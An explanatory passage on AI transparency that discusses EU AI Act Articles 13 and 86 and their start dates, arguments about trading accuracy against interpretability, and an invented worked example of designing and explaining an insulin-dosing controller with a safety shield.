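The European Commission's text of *Article 13* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It calls for "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency, which leaves room for partial or approximate explanations. Rao suggests that the article may contradict itself for complex models, because it requires transparency while the system also has to remain accurate, but the wording requires less transparency than that reading implies.

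The instructions for use must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that is relevant to the organisation using the system, such as its purpose, tested accuracy and known risks. This does not seem to demand the impossible, because a company can correctly report in one line that its system is right 94% of the time without describing what the system does for every input. The instructions have to cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable."

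*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to the systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring, except those for critical infrastructure. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the "main elements of the decision taken."

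So neither article requires complete faithfulness, and the theorems about short explanations don't make either one impossible to satisfy. It is harder to decide what counts as a main element under Article 86. An exact rule that covers the applicant's case, or a change that would have reversed the decision, would be more dependable than the SHAP ranking a bank might want to send her.

Articles 13 and 86 have different starting dates. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.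 But it depends on a classification of high-risk systems that mostly doesn't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right it grants before then.

Both articles are incomplete by Rao's criterion because they set no limit on an explanation's length or error. Technical standards could supply these limits, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Companies therefore have little official guidance on how accurate an explanation has to be.

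### When metrics conflict but values do not

Fazelpour argues that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability doesn't force a designer to choose between good decisions and public trust, because people usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as safety, trust or the chance to challenge a decision. A measure of interpretability may do little for that purpose. In one case he cites, people trusted predictions less after learning that they came from a simple decision tree. Other methods may also serve the purpose better, such as testing a medical system on more varied groups of patients.

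Measures of accuracy can also mislead. Fazelpour discusses a system that used patients' healthcare spending as a proxy for their need for care, although spending was an especially unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients. A model that is worse at predicting spending might be better at identifying the sickest patients.

A less accurate model can also lead to better decisions when people work with it. Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and doctors notice 2 of the errors, while an interpretable model is wrong in 13 and doctors notice 8. If the doctors don't overrule any correct answers, they make 8 mistakes with the opaque model and 5 with the interpretable one. Fazelpour makes a similar argument about model updates. A new version may be more accurate overall but make errors in cases where doctors had learned to rely on the old one, so they may make worse decisions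 with it.

These gains depend on how people use the system, so the designer has to test them. Fazelpour notes that some post-hoc explanations have made experts less vigilant, and he accepts that some conflicts between values are real. The ventilator simulation measured deaths, which matter in themselves, so only a benefit outside the simulation, such as fewer mistakes by tired doctors, could make up for the extra deaths under small trees.

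### A worked review of an insulin controller

All the figures about the controller in this example are invented. A company is designing a pump that chooses an insulin dose every hour for people with diabetes. Its target is to keep patients' blood sugar in the healthy range at least 75% of the time. It also has three requirements:

- The chance of a dangerously low blood sugar level must be at most 1% per patient per year.
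- The controller must be a decision tree with at most 15 leaves.
- The controller may use only the current blood sugar reading.

The company uses a simulator to estimate the best result for each combination.

| Requirements removed | Best time in healthy range |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Safety limit | 74% |
| Small tree | 66% |
| Current reading only | 67% |
| Safety limit and small tree | 77% |
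| Safety limit and current reading only | 76% |
| Small tree and current reading only | 79% |
| All three | 82% |

No single change is enough. Even removing the safety limit entirely would get the controller to only 74%. A larger policy adds 2 points and a record of earlier doses adds 3, but together they add 15. This is because the record shows how much insulin is still active in the patient's body, and a small tree has too few leaves to use that information well.

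The company therefore keeps the safety limit and gives up the other two requirements. It adds a shield that blocks risky doses. The shield also blocks some harmless doses, which lowers the time in the healthy range from 79% to 77%, still above the target.

The company then has to set the shield's threshold. The pump gives 8,760 hourly doses a year, and small risks can add up. Dividing the yearly limit of 1% equally among the doses allows each one a risk of about one in 876,000. This guarantees the yearly limit in the company's model of the body, but the model may be wrong about real patients. If 300 patients used the pump for a year without a dangerous low, the company could be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 1%. If one patient had a dangerous low, the company would need about 470 patients in total for the same confidence. Patients, doctors and regulators should decide whether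 the limit should be 1%.

Patients and doctors need different explanations. A patient whose pump has withheld insulin can read the shield's reason, such as that her blood sugar is falling and two units from earlier doses are still active. Her doctor may want to know why the pump gave 1.2 units when 0.8 was also safe. The shield provides no reason for that choice, but the doctor can run the controller with other blood sugar levels to see what dose it would have given. The company could also provide a one-page summary that predicts the dose to within half a unit in 92% of hours. The company should state this figure and check whether the other 8% of hours are concentrated in particular situations, such as after exercise.

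In the EU, the pump's software would probably count as high-risk AI in a medical device. The deadline for such devices is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The requirements could still change, because the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) let the Commission limit Article 13 where a product's own safety law gives at least equal protection. Article 86 would probably not apply, since Annex III doesn't list insulin dosing.

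The company has a reason to explain the pump's decisions even if no law requires it. Suppose patients who don't understand why the pump withholds insulin keep it switched off 10% of the time, and their blood sugar is in the healthy range for only 55% of those hours. Their overall time in that range then falls from 77% to 74.8%, just below the target. If the shield's explanations reduced the time switched off to 2%, the overall figure would be 76.6%. The company should measure in its trial how long patients keep the pump off, with and without the explanations.
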